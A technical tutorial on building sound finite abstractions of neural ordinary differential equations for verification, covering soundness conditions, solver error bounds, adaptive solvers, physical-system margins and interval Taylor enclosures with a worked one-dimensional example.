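# Sound finite abstractions of neural ordinary differential equations

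## Neural ODEs, cells and what a sound abstraction promises

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a model of change over time in which a trained neural network supplies the rate of change. It is written dx/dt = f(x), where x is the state of the system (a list of n real numbers) and f is the network. The answer is the state reached by following this rate of change for some length of time, rather than the direct output of the network. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018) introduced the idea. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) describes two uses for it. A neural ODE can replace a stack of similar layers inside a larger network, in which case the time span is fixed, usually at 1, and only the final state matters. It can also model a physical process or a time series,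 in which case the user chooses the time span and the states along the way matter too.

Using a neural ODE as a model raises questions like "can this temperature ever pass 90 degrees?" Simulation can't settle them because there are infinitely many starting states and each simulation follows only one. A finite abstraction divides the state space into finitely many regions and records, as a graph, which regions the model can move to from each region. A model checker, a program that explores every path of a finite system, can then analyse the graph. Its result applies to the neural ODE only if the graph includes every move the model can make between regions, and ensuring this is nearly all of the difficulty.

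### The flow map, and why it exists

The flow map φ_t takes the model's state x at time 0 to its state φ_t(x) at time t. For φ_t to be a function, each starting state must have exactly one solution.

If the network f is Lipschitz, Picard's theorem guarantees exactly one solution from each starting state. Lipschitz means that there is a constant L with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all states x and y, so the velocity can change only by a limited amount between nearby states. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* notes that the theorem applies when the network has finite weights and Lipschitz nonlinearities, such as tanh or ReLU. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) points out that a network is usually a composition of Lipschitz functions and is therefore Lipschitz itself.

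A continuous f does not guarantee a unique solution. *Foundation Inference Models for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) presents Picard's theorem alongside Peano's, which requires only that f be continuous and guarantees only that at least one solution exists. For example, dx/dt = √|x| with x(0) = 0 has both x(t) = 0 and x(t) = t²/4 as solutions for t ≥ 0. Such a model has no flow map, and a sound abstraction of it would have to cover every solution.

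A global Lipschitz bound also means that the solution exists for all time, which *Universal Approximation Property of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) relies on to define its flow. Without a global bound, solutions can diverge to infinity in finite time, as those of dx/dt = x² do from any positive starting point. The bound is worth checking for architectures that multiply activations, since the products may not be globally Lipschitz.

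### How this differs from a network that steps

Some learned models move in discrete steps, x' = N(x), so one evaluation of the network is one transition. Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, abstract such models directly. They use a set-valued reachability tool to propagate a whole region through the layers, then record a transition to every region that the output set intersects.

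In a neural ODE, a pass through the layers gives only the velocity f(x). The transition takes x to φ_τ(x) for a chosen sampling time τ, and computing it means solving a differential equation that has a closed-form solution only in special cases, such as when f is linear. A tool therefore has to bound both the network's output and the solution of the differential equation.

Exact reachability is undecidable in general, even for networks that run in discrete steps. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied ReLU networks only four neurons wide, applied repeatedly to their own output. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some point of a starting box ever reaches a target box. Limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable but computationally hard (NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, NEXP-complete if in binary).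 The same results hold for discretized neural ODEs in dimension 5.

A single transition of a neural ODE is an easier problem, since numerical methods can approximate φ_τ(x) to any desired accuracy. But the boundary between two regions can fall between the approximate and exact values, putting them in different regions. The practical solution is to compute an over-approximation, which is a set guaranteed to contain the true one.

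### The running example

Take the one-dimensional model

dx/dt = −x + 1.5 tanh(x), for x between −2 and 2.

This is about the smallest neural ODE with interesting behaviour. It has one tanh neuron with output weight 1.5 and a linear term that pulls the state towards 0. Its equilibria, where the velocity is zero, are 0 and about ±1.29. The state drifts away from 0 and towards the outer two. At −2 and 2 the velocity has magnitude about 0.55 and points inward, so no trajectory leaves [−2, 2].

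The derivative of the right-hand side is −1 + 1.5(1 − tanh²x). It equals 0.5 at x = 0 and falls as x moves away from 0 but stays above −1, so the model is Lipschitz with L = 1. Because the derivative lies between −1 and 0.5, the gap between neighbouring trajectories changes over a time of 0.5 by a factor between e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 and e^(0.25) ≈ 1.28.

If we divide [−2, 2] into 40 intervals of width 0.1 and set τ = 0.5, the states that start in one interval fill an interval at most 0.13 wide half a time unit later. That interval can intersect at most three of the 40.

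### Cells, end sets and tubes

The 40 intervals are cells. In n dimensions the cells are usually boxes, and together they must cover the whole state space. Where trajectories can leave the region of interest, *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) covers the outside with unbounded "overflow" cells, so that leaving also counts as a move to a cell. A finite abstraction is a transition system with a finite set of cells as its states and a pair A → B for each move it allows in one sampling time.

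Whether a pair belongs on the list depends on two sets. The end set of a cell A, {φ_τ(x) : x in A}, contains the points that trajectories starting in A reach at time τ. The reachable tube of A, the union of {φ_t(x) : x in A} over all t from 0 to τ, contains every point those trajectories pass through up to time τ.

The cell [0.5, 0.6] illustrates the difference between the end set and the tube. An ordinary numerical solver gives φ_τ(0.5) ≈ 0.6001 and φ_τ(0.6) ≈ 0.7035. Trajectories on a line cannot cross (two solutions would then pass through one point), so the end set is the interval between those two values. It touches the cells [0.6, 0.7] and [0.7, 0.8]. The tube runs from 0.5 to 0.7035, so it also touches the starting cell. The end set clears the starting cell by only about 0.0001, and an inaccurate solver could easily put its lower endpoint on the wrong side. Two trajectories determine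 the whole end set here because the system is one-dimensional. In two or more dimensions, the image of a box is generally curved, and following its corners is not enough.

The literature uses "reachable set" loosely, for either the states reached at the final time (the end set) or the states reached at any time in the interval. *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of neural ODE* (Sayed, 2025) uses it for the end set. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define both sets, but their formula for the final time lets t range over the whole interval. Anyone using sets computed by a tool therefore needs to know which of the two it returns.

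### The soundness condition

An abstraction is sound if it contains the transition A → B whenever some trajectory that starts in cell A is in cell B after time τ. Equivalently, it contains A → B whenever the end set of A intersects B.

The implication runs in one direction only. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025) build the same one-way condition into their definition of an abstraction in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, write "if and only if", which describes the smallest sound abstraction. That abstraction is ideal, but building it requires exact end sets. In practice, it is enough to follow the rule in Reissig and colleagues that every cell that meets the end set must be a successor. An over-approximation of the end set is enough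 to find these cells, because if a set W contains the end set, every cell that meets the end set also meets W.

*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different condition, which is that the end set must lie inside the union of A's successors. If the cells don't overlap, the two conditions are equivalent. If neighbouring cells share an edge, this one is a little weaker but still enough for verification, because a trajectory that lands exactly on the edge needs only one of the two neighbours as a successor. The stricter rule has almost no drawback, though, and it means the builder doesn't have to think about edges.

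### Why a safety proof carries over

Suppose a model checker has searched the abstraction and found no path from the initial cells to a cell touching the unsafe set. Let x₀ be any permitted starting state, and let x_k = φ_τ(x_(k−1)) be the state at the k-th sampling instant.

1. The cells cover the state space, so each x_k lies in some cell A_k.
2. The trajectory from x_(k−1) starts in A_(k−1) and is in A_k after time τ, so soundness gives A_(k−1) → A_k.
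3. Therefore A₀, A₁, A₂, … is a path of the abstraction.
4. No such path touches the unsafe set, so no x_k is unsafe.

That is the whole argument. It holds for every k, although the builder only ever followed trajectories for a time τ. The network's velocity depends on the state and not on the clock, so the transitions found for one sampling period serve for all later ones. In the running example, the exact transitions from [0.5, 0.6] lead only to cells between 0.5 and 1.3, and a search over eight cells therefore shows that a state starting there never exceeds 1.3 at any sampling instant, however long the model runs. (Safety between the instants needs the tube.)

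The argument also applies beyond safety. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) proves a version for linear temporal logic, a language for claims that use words like "always" and "eventually". The proof shows that if the real system violates a claim, the abstraction contains a path that violates it too, so a claim that holds on every path of the abstraction also holds for the real system.

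Peper and colleagues list four mistakes that inexperienced builders tend to make, each of which breaks a line of the argument. Leaving part of the state space without a cell breaks line 1. Omitting a transition breaks line 2, and so does pruning an awkward transition without proving it is safe to remove. Line 4 fails if the builder translates the specification carelessly, for instance by counting a cell as safe when only part of it is.

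### What extra transitions cost

If the abstraction also has a transition that no trajectory makes, all four lines still hold, because the path A₀, A₁, A₂, … is still there. But the checker has more paths to search, and if one of them reaches an unsafe cell, the proof fails even though the model may be safe. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer give the extreme case of an abstraction with a single cell, which is sound but proves only that the state stays in the state space. Smaller cells give more precise answers but make the graph larger.

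Loose enclosures are one source of extra behaviour, but some would remain even with exact end sets. For example, the cell [0.1, 0.2] has an end set of roughly [0.128, 0.254]. This overlaps the cell, so soundness requires the self-loop [0.1, 0.2] → [0.1, 0.2]. The abstraction therefore contains a path that stays in this cell for ever, although even the slowest real trajectory, which starts at 0.1, has left after three sampling periods. *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025) describes the same effect in control problems. The extra path doesn't affect the proof that the state never exceeds 1.3, but it prevents the abstraction from proving that the state eventually reaches a given region.

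Deleting such self-loops can make a sound abstraction unsound. Peper and colleagues allow this after a proof that every trajectory leaves the cell within a fixed number of steps (they also offer a sampled version, which holds only with a stated confidence). Yang and colleagues delete self-loops based on sampled traces, assuming that traces linger in a cell only if it contains an invariant set, meaning a set that trajectories never leave. Sampling can miss a real self-loop, such as the one on the cell [0, 0.1], where a trajectory that starts at exactly 0 stays there. If someone draws a hundred random starting states from this cell, there is about a 90% chance that all hundred trajectories leave within 28 steps, which would make the loop look like an artefact.

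### The job in order

1. **Fix the model.** Write down the equation, the weights, the region and τ, and say whether the claim concerns the exact solutions or the output of a particular solver, since the two differ.
2. **Enclose its trajectories.** For each cell, compute a set that contains the end set, and one that contains the tube if the claim covers the time between sampling instants.
3. **Intersect with the cells.** Record a transition to every cell that the enclosure touches, and treat a doubtful contact as a contact.
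4. **Account for every error.** Each approximation, from the integration formula down to the last rounded digit, must either widen an enclosure or appear as a condition in the final claim.
5. **Check the result.** A simulated move with no matching transition, once solver error is ruled out as the cause, refutes soundness at a stroke. A million simulated moves that all match do not prove it.

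## Deciding which trajectories the abstraction must cover

"The model" can mean the exact solution of the differential equation, the numbers that a particular solver produces, or the physical system whose data trained the network. From the same starting state, these reach slightly different states, which can lie in different cells, so an abstraction can be sound for one and unsound for another. Fixed-step and adaptive-step solvers need different treatment, so there are four cases to distinguish.

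| Object | Where a state x goes in one sampling time τ | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact flow | φ_τ(x), the exact solution of dx/dt = f(x) | The claim concerns the equation itself |
| Fixed-step solver | The result of τ/h steps of one formula | The deployed software runs that formula with that h |
| Adaptive solver | The result of steps whose lengths depend on x | The deployed software runs a solver such as dopri5, a common method that adjusts its own step |
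| Physical system | Wherever the real system goes | The network stands in for a machine or a natural process |

An image classifier that contains a neural ODE runs a numerical solver, so a guarantee about the exact flow is useful there only if someone shows how the solver's trajectories relate to that flow. An engineer who trained a network on data from a pump needs the abstraction to cover the behavior of the pump itself.

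The first three objects agree at equilibria but generally differ elsewhere. *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (2026) points out that every stage of an explicit Runge–Kutta formula (the family that includes most everyday solvers) is zero wherever the velocity is zero, so a solver started at an equilibrium stays there, whatever the step size.

### A transition that one Euler step misses

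Euler's method is the simplest solver. It treats the velocity as constant over each integration step of length h, so it moves the state from x to x + h·f(x).

In the running example with τ = 0.5, the exact end set of the cell [0.4, 0.5] is about [0.4906, 0.6001], which touches the cells [0.4, 0.5], [0.5, 0.6] and [0.6, 0.7]. A sound abstraction of the exact flow therefore needs three transitions from this cell. A single Euler step of 0.5 gives about [0.4850, 0.5966], which does not reach 0.6, so an abstraction built from it has only the first two.

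Two is the right number for software that takes one Euler step of 0.5. The same abstraction is unsound for the exact flow, because the trajectory from 0.5 reaches 0.6001 and no transition covers it. Only starting states above about 0.4999, roughly 1/850 of the cell, lead to the missing transition, so a hundred random simulations would all miss it nearly 90% of the time, even with a perfect solver.

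The next cell, [0.5, 0.6], has the opposite problem. Its exact end set starts at 0.6001, so the exact flow needs no self-loop there. But an Euler step takes 0.5 to 0.5966, which is still inside the cell. Using the exact-flow abstraction to verify the deployed Euler model would therefore lead to the false conclusion that the model always leaves the cell within one sampling time.

A smaller Euler step can still miss a transition. For example, ten steps of 0.05 take 0.5 to about 0.5998, which misses the transition to [0.6, 0.7]. The error goes to zero as the step size h shrinks, but we can't tell whether a given h is small enough without a bound on the error.

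### Bounding the Euler error

The standard bound needs two constants, L and M. L is a Lipschitz constant of f, as in the previous section, and must hold on a region that contains the exact states, the Euler states and the line segments between them. M is an upper bound on the magnitude of the acceleration, |d²x/dt²|, along the exact trajectories. By the chain rule, the acceleration is f′(x)f(x), where f′ is the Jacobian of f, so M can be any upper bound on |f′(x)f(x)| over the reachable tube.

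Let e_k be the distance between the exact state and the Euler state after k steps.

1. Both start from the same state, so e₀ = 0.
2. Over one step, Taylor's theorem says that the exact solution moves from x to x + h·f(x) plus a remainder of size at most h²M/2. Euler's method omits the remainder.
3. Euler's method also evaluates f at a slightly wrong state. That changes the velocity by at most L·e_k, and the step by at most hL·e_k.
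4. Together these give e_(k+1) ≤ (1 + hL)e_k + h²M/2.
5. Applying this N = τ/h times and summing the geometric series gives e_N ≤ (hM/2L)((1 + hL)^N − 1).
6. Since 1 + hL ≤ e^(hL), the power is at most e^(Lτ).

The result is

|φ_τ(x) − Euler(x)| ≤ (hM/2L)(e^(Lτ) − 1).

Computing M seems circular, because M depends on the tube, which the builder is trying to find. A crude enclosure of the tube avoids this problem. In the running example, the speed is at most 0.56 on [−2, 2], so in half a time unit a trajectory from [0.4, 0.5] stays between 0.12 and 0.78. On that interval, |f′(x)f(x)| is at most 0.052. With L = 1 and h = τ = 0.5, the error bound is about 0.0084, and the actual errors at the two ends of the cell are about 0.0056 and 0.0035.

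It is worth computing M separately for each cell. A single M taken over the whole of [−2, 2] would also be sound, but it would be about 0.5 and give an error bound of about 0.08, nearly the width of a cell.

### Carrying soundness from one object to another

An error bound between two rules for moving a state through one sampling time lets a builder compute with one rule and get an abstraction that is sound for both. Let P and Q be two such rules, for example the Euler solver and the exact flow, and suppose that |P(x) − Q(x)| ≤ ε for every x in a cell A. Let W be a set that contains P(x) for every x in A. Each Q(x) lies within ε of some point of W, so widening W by ε in every direction gives a set that contains the end set of A under Q. If the builder does this for every cell A and records a transition from A to each cell that the widened set touches, the abstraction is sound for Q. It is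 also sound for P, because the widened set contains W.

For [0.4, 0.5], widening the Euler interval by 0.0084 and rounding outwards gives [0.476, 0.606]. This overlaps [0.6, 0.7], which restores the missing transition, and here the widening adds no transitions that are absent from the exact flow. With ten steps of 0.05, the error bound falls to about 0.0008, which is still enough to move the upper end from 0.5998 to above 0.6.

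The soundness argument applies the error bound anew at each sampling instant, starting from the cell that contains the actual state under Q. The Euler model and the exact flow can drift far apart over a long run, but soundness only requires comparing them within a single sampling period. The error therefore does not accumulate across periods, and the exponent is Lτ however long the system runs.

It is easy to lose track of which object a computation is about. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026), in *TNODEV*, a verification toolbox for neural ODEs, define the reachable set by the exact solution map. Their method then bounds that set by solving a larger, auxiliary differential equation with a numerical solver. The theorem behind the method is about the exact solution of the auxiliary equation, so the computed interval is a proved enclosure only if it also allows for that solver's error. (Validated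 integration, the subject of the next section, encloses the exact solution directly.)

### The same idea with a set in place of a number

Each block of a residual network adds a correction to its input, sending u to u + f(u). This is one Euler step of size 1 for the neural ODE u' = f(u). *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) bounds the difference between such a block and the ODE's exact flow at time 1, then uses the bound to transfer safety proofs between the two.

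They keep the error as a set. Taylor's theorem gives it as ½f′(x)f(x), evaluated at some unknown point x on the trajectory. Their procedure encloses the reachable tube over the time from 0 to 1, bounds ½f′(x)f(x) over that enclosure, and adds the resulting error set to an enclosure of the residual network's outputs. The addition is a Minkowski sum, meaning that every error in one set is added to every point in the other. To go from the neural ODE to the residual network, the procedure adds the negated error set. (Subtracting one set from the other is a different operation and would be wrong here.)

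The paper evaluates the whole Taylor remainder at a single intermediate time, but in several dimensions each component of the state generally has its own intermediate time. Taylor's theorem guarantees that the error lies in the convex hull of the values ½f′(x)f(x) along the trajectory, which is the smallest convex set containing them. Someone who reuses the method with a non-convex enclosure of those values might therefore miss the error. The experiment encloses them in a box, which is convex, so its error bound is unaffected.

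The experiment uses a five-dimensional tanh network that approximates a system with an attracting fixed point. The largest component of the error set is 0.064. Sayed and colleagues compare this with an adapted version of an earlier scalar bound, which in this setting is the Euler bound above with h = τ = 1. The Lipschitz constant is 3.62, so the factor (e^L − 1)/L is about 10 and the scalar bound is 0.64. They report that their error set is about 16 million times smaller by volume than the one from the scalar bound. The reachable set fitted inside the safe set when widened by the new error set, but not when widened by the scalar bound.

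The figure of 16 million is the product of two factors. The first, 100,000, comes from a factor of 10 in each of five dimensions. That factor of 10 describes how errors grow over many steps, so it does not apply to a single step from an exact starting state, where there is no earlier error to grow and line 4 of the derivation gives h²M/2 directly. The second, about 160, comes from using a box fitted to the errors instead of a cube as wide as the largest error, and this is the real advantage of working with sets.

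The procedure also saves less effort than its aim suggests. It is meant to verify one model without running verification tools on the other, but in both directions it starts by running a reachability tool on the neural ODE to get the tube. The transfer is most useful when a rough tube is easy to compute but a tight end set is hard to compute. The experiment covers only smooth activations, though Sayed and colleagues note that ReLU could be handled in principle, since the argument only needs bounded derivatives.

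### When the solver chooses its own steps

An adaptive solver computes each step twice, with formulas of different accuracy, and uses the difference to estimate the error. If the estimate is too large, the solver rejects the step and tries a shorter one; if it is small, the solver lengthens the next step. The user's tolerance applies to these estimates, so it is not a proven bound on the final error. *Training Neural ODEs Using Fully Discretized Simultaneous Optimization* (2025) warns that errors from individual steps can accumulate into a large global error, and that adaptive solvers may still behave unpredictably on unseen data.

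Because the solver's error estimate depends on the state, two starting states in the same cell can follow different sequences of steps. The output can jump where the solver switches from accepting a step to rejecting it, so following the two endpoints of an interval is no longer enough to bound the outputs, even in one dimension. An ordinary adaptive solver can also pick any step length in a continuous range, so a single cell gives rise to infinitely many step sequences.

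Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, make this manageable by changing the solver. Their controlled adaptive solver can only multiply the step by a fixed whole number α, keep it, or divide it by α and try again. In their experiments α is 2. Writing E for the error estimate divided by the tolerance, and p for the order of the solver, the rule is:

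- If E ≤ α^(−p), accept the step and multiply the step length by α.
- If E is above that but at most 1, accept the step and keep the length.
- If E > 1, reject the step and divide the length by α.

The verifier GAINS applies this rule to a whole set of states at once by computing an interval that contains E for every state in the set. If that interval straddles a threshold, GAINS follows both branches. For example, with an integration time of 1 and a first step of ½, the bounds on E may allow either acceptance or rejection. One branch then continues from time ½ with step ½, and the other restarts from time 0 with step ¼. When branches later reach the same time point with the same step length, GAINS merges them into one set that covers the states from both. Merging reduces the number of solver steps to analyse from exponential in the integration time T to roughly T² log² T.

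The step sequence is quite sensitive to the input. Zeqiri and colleagues searched for small changes to an image that would alter the step sequence of an image classifier. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, this attack succeeded for 98.9% of images on a normally trained network. Training with GAINS lowered the rate to between 65% and 73%. An analysis that assumed the step sequence of the unperturbed image would therefore have missed some of the possible computations for most images.

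GAINS certified correct classification for 89% of test images at that perturbation size, but only on networks trained for certification. It certified none on networks with normal or adversarial training. This kind of guarantee is therefore unlikely to be available for an existing network that was not trained for it.

The guarantee also holds only for the modified solver, so the deployed software must use that solver. Zeqiri and colleagues observe that earlier work, including the reachability analysis by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, examined only the differential equation and left out the solver. Analyzing the equation alone is legitimate if the claim is about the equation.

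Turning such an analysis into a sound abstraction also requires that the state at one sampling instant determine the state at the next. An adaptive solver that carries its last step length into the next sampling period violates this condition, because two runs in the same state can then continue differently. Either the software must restart the solver with the same initial step at every sampling instant, or the abstraction must include the step length in its state. Zeqiri and colleagues fix the initial step after training, which fits the first option.

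### Trained networks can depend on their solver

Training usually compares the solver's output with the data, and the network can compensate for the solver's errors. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that the network represents the exact flow, with the solver adding only a little noise.

Suppose the true system is dx/dt = −x, and someone fits the model dx/dt = ax to noise-free observations 0.5 time units apart, using one Euler step between them. The true state shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 between observations, and the Euler step multiplies it by 1 + 0.5a. The fit is perfect when these factors are equal, which gives a ≈ −0.787 rather than the true value of −1. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (Farenga and Manzoni, 2026) states the general form of this result, due to Lu and Tsai, for any Runge–Kutta solver.

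This trained model has the wrong velocity everywhere except at 0, yet its Euler output matches the physical system exactly. Its exact flow doesn't match the system, because it multiplies the state by about 0.675 in the same time. Replacing the Euler step with a more accurate solver would therefore make the predictions worse.

Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (later retitled *ResNet After All?*), found the same effect in real networks. They trained classifiers on two synthetic datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, using Euler's method and a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method with a range of step sizes. They then tested each network with other step sizes, and the Euler-trained networks with other solvers as well. A more accurate solver should not reduce the classification accuracy of a network that represents a differential equation, but it did so sharply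 for networks trained with large steps. On one of the synthetic tasks, a network trained with steps of 1/8 also had numerical trajectories that crossed each other, which exact solutions cannot do.

The dependence disappeared below a critical step size, which differed between datasets and was larger for the fourth-order method than for Euler's. Adaptive solvers showed the same change at a critical tolerance. Accuracy with the original solver did not clearly depend on the training step size, so it could not be used to detect steps that were too large.

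Ott and colleagues suggest swapping in a more accurate solver and checking whether performance drops. A drop is good evidence that the exact flow is the wrong object to abstract. No drop is weaker evidence that it is the right one, because a classifier gives the same label to many nearby final states. The solvers' results could still differ by more than the 0.0035 that loses a transition in the running example.

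Later results on time series mostly agree. *A Weak Penalty Neural ODE for Learning Chaotic Dynamics from Noisy Time Series* (2025) ran models trained with dopri5 under four other solvers for about 20 Lyapunov times (a Lyapunov time is roughly how long a chaotic system takes to amplify a small error by a factor of e). A standard neural ODE settled into different long-run behaviour under different solvers. A variant trained on short segments diverged until the numbers overflowed under Euler's method and the midpoint method. Farenga and Manzoni likewise found that models trained on trajectories overfit both the solver and its step size. Models trained with their method, which fits estimated velocities without running a solver, kept their accuracy when the solver changed.

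However, *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) compared Euler's method, a fourth-order method and dopri5, and found no significant difference in training. It attributes this to the simplicity of the system studied, for which solver errors were negligible. Dependence on the solver is a risk to check for, but not every network need have it.

### Reaching the physical system

Let the real system obey dx/dt = g(x) with an unknown g, and suppose that somebody has proved |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ throughout the region of interest. Start the network and the real system from the same state and let e(t) be the distance between them at time t. Their velocities differ for two reasons. The network is in a different state by now, which contributes at most L·e(t), and it has a different velocity even in the same state, which contributes at most δ. The distance therefore grows at a rate of at most L·e + δ.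 Solving that from e(0) = 0 gives

e(τ) ≤ (δ/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1).

Farenga and Manzoni prove this bound in a form convenient for verification, because L is the Lipschitz constant of the learned network, which the builder can compute, and the proof does not require the real system to have a global Lipschitz constant. The velocity error has to satisfy the bound only along the real system's trajectories.

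The inflation argument then works as before. In the running example, δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.5 give a margin of about 0.0065. For the five-dimensional network of Sayed and colleagues (L = 3.62), the same δ with τ = 1 would require a margin of about 0.1.

The Euler bound has the same form with hM/2 in place of δ, so a step of size h requires no more margin than a velocity error of hM/2. If the abstraction is computed with Euler steps but must cover the physical system's trajectories, the builder adds the two margins, which gives (δ + hM/2)(e^(Lτ) − 1)/L.

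The difficulty is finding δ. A low test error doesn't provide one, for several reasons.

The test usually measures the wrong quantity because, as *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* notes, the data for an unknown system are normally trajectories, and nobody observes the velocity. In the linear example above, the test error is zero but the velocity is wrong by 21%. Ott and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a classification task where they knew the true velocity field. The trained network classified most of the test data correctly, but its field had no attracting points, while the true field had one for each class.

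Trajectories determine the velocity only at the states they visit, as Farenga and Manzoni point out, but the abstraction's cells cover the whole region. In cells that no trajectory visits, the network extrapolates, and the test set contains no data to check its behaviour against.

Finally, a test error is usually an average over a sample, but δ must bound the error at every state. Even if f and g agree exactly at a million points, they can differ by any amount elsewhere unless there is a limit on how fast they vary. Data can yield a δ when a Lipschitz constant L_g for the real system is known. If an engineer measures the velocity without noise at enough points that every state is within a distance r of one of them, δ can be the largest measured error plus (L + L_g)r. The constant L_g has to come from outside the data, for example from physics, and the number of measurements needed grows exponentially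 with the dimension.

Proved values of δ exist for networks that approximate a known equation. In *Neural Abstractions* (2023), Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe train a network to imitate a given nonlinear system and certify a bound on the velocity error everywhere in the region. They then treat the error as a bounded disturbance d and analyse dx/dt = f(x) + d. Every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of this one for some disturbance, so a safety proof for the new system also holds for the original. A builder can do the same with a reachability tool that accepts disturbances, instead of widening the end sets afterwards.

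Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, make the certification faster. They divide the region into boxes, and in each box they replace the known equation with a linear approximation plus a proved bound on the difference between the two. A neural network verifier then searches the box for any state where the error could exceed the target. If it finds one, they check that state against the true equation. If the violation is real, the target is not met. Otherwise, they split the box and try again. The method handled systems of up to seven dimensions.

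An abstraction that covers the physical system doesn't strictly need the system's equation. Mathiesen and colleagues note that linear upper and lower bounds on the true velocity are enough. But those bounds must be proved, and if the system is known only through recorded trajectories, there may be no basis for a proof. The builder can still make a sound claim about the network's exact flow or about the deployed solver. To extend that claim to the physical system, the builder must state |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ as an assumption, with the same δ used in the margins.

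## Enclosing trajectories with interval Taylor methods

The Euler bound in the previous section needed a constant M that someone had to work out for each cell, and it widened the result equally on both sides. Validated integration computes an error bound automatically at every step. A validated solver takes a box of starting states and returns a set that provably contains the exact solution from each of them. It stores the error bound as a set, so an error that can only be positive widens the result only upwards.

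### Arithmetic on intervals

Interval arithmetic computes with intervals in place of numbers, so that the result of each operation contains every possible outcome:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] · [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd

An increasing function such as tanh sends [a, b] to [tanh a, tanh b]. If a program replaces every operation in a formula with its interval version, the result contains the whole range of the formula over the input box. (The software also has to round lower ends down and upper ends up.)

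Interval arithmetic can give a result much wider than the true range because it treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate unknown. This is called the dependency problem. *DEMOTAYLORMODEL Short demonstration of the Taylor model toolbox*, from the MATLAB interval package INTLAB, gives the standard example. If R = [−3, 5], then R − R comes out as [−8, 8], although any number minus itself is 0.

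The way a formula is written affects the bounds that interval arithmetic gives. With x₁ and x₂ both in [−1, 1], the expression (x₁ + x₂)² gives [0, 4], but the expanded form x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² gives [−2, 4]. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) plots a similar pair of expressions and repeats both calculations with the input box split into 1,024 pieces. Splitting can tighten the bounds and never loosens them, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the dimension.

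### A rough box for the whole step

A validated step of length h starts with a search for a box B that contains the trajectories during the whole step, not just at the end. The solver guesses a B and checks

X₀ + [0, h]·f(B) ⊆ B,

where X₀ is the box of starting states. The left side contains every state that a trajectory could reach within time h if its velocity always belonged to f(B). This check is the Picard test.

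The proof first works with arbitrary curves, so it can use velocities from B to show that the trajectory stays in B without circular reasoning.

1. For a starting state x₀ in X₀, let T be the operation that turns a curve x(t) into the curve x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds. The exact solution is the curve that T leaves unchanged.
2. Take any curve that stays in B. Its velocities f(x(s)) lie in f(B), and so does their average (interval arithmetic returns f(B) as a box, and a box contains the averages of its points). The new curve therefore stays in X₀ + [0, h]·f(B), which is inside B.
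3. Start from the constant curve x₀ and apply T again and again. Every curve in the sequence stays in B.
4. If f is Lipschitz on B, the sequence converges to the exact solution. B includes its boundary, so the solution stays in B too.

The test also proves that the solution exists up to time h, which is useful for networks without a global Lipschitz bound.

In the running example, we can apply the test to the cell [0.4, 0.5] with h = 0.5 and the guess B = [0.4, 0.61]. On B, f is increasing, so its exact range is [f(0.4), f(0.61)], or about [0.1699, 0.2062]. The left side of the test is [0.4, 0.5] + [0, 0.1031] = [0.4, 0.6031], which lies inside B, so the test succeeds. No trajectory from the cell leaves B in the next half time unit, so B is already a sound enclosure of the reachable tube.

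*A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2025) proves a more general version of the test that also requires X₀ to lie in the interior of B. The guess above fails this condition because both boxes start at 0.4. The argument above doesn't need the condition, and *Under the Hood of a Stand-Alone Lagrangian Reachability Tool* (Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues, 2019) states the test without it. To use Zhang and Yap's theorem, one can lower the bottom of B to 0.39, which hardly changes the result.

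### The same test with naive evaluation

The formula f(x) = −x + 1.5 tanh(x) contains x twice. Direct interval evaluation on B therefore gives

[−0.61, −0.4] + [0.5699, 0.8162] ≈ [−0.040, 0.416],

which is more than 12 times as wide as the exact range. The left side of the Picard test becomes about [0.38, 0.71], and the test fails.

A larger guess doesn't help much, because f(B) grows with B. With naive evaluation and h = 0.5, the smallest box that passes is about [−1.06, 1.74]. This box covers most of the state space, so a remainder computed over it would be useless.

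One remedy is a shorter step. With h = 0.1, the box [0.4, 0.535] passes even with naive evaluation, but covering the same time takes five steps instead of one. Another is to evaluate the derivative first. The formula 0.5 − 1.5 tanh²(x) contains x only once, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range on B, about [0.056, 0.284]. Since this range is positive, f is increasing on B, and its values at the two endpoints give its exact range.

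In higher dimensions, the usual tool is the mean-value form f(m) + f′(B)·(B − m), where m is the midpoint of B. With this form, the check passes here for the slightly larger box [0.4, 0.62]. For larger smooth networks, *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends this approach to a third-order expansion of the whole network, which also uses the network's curvature.

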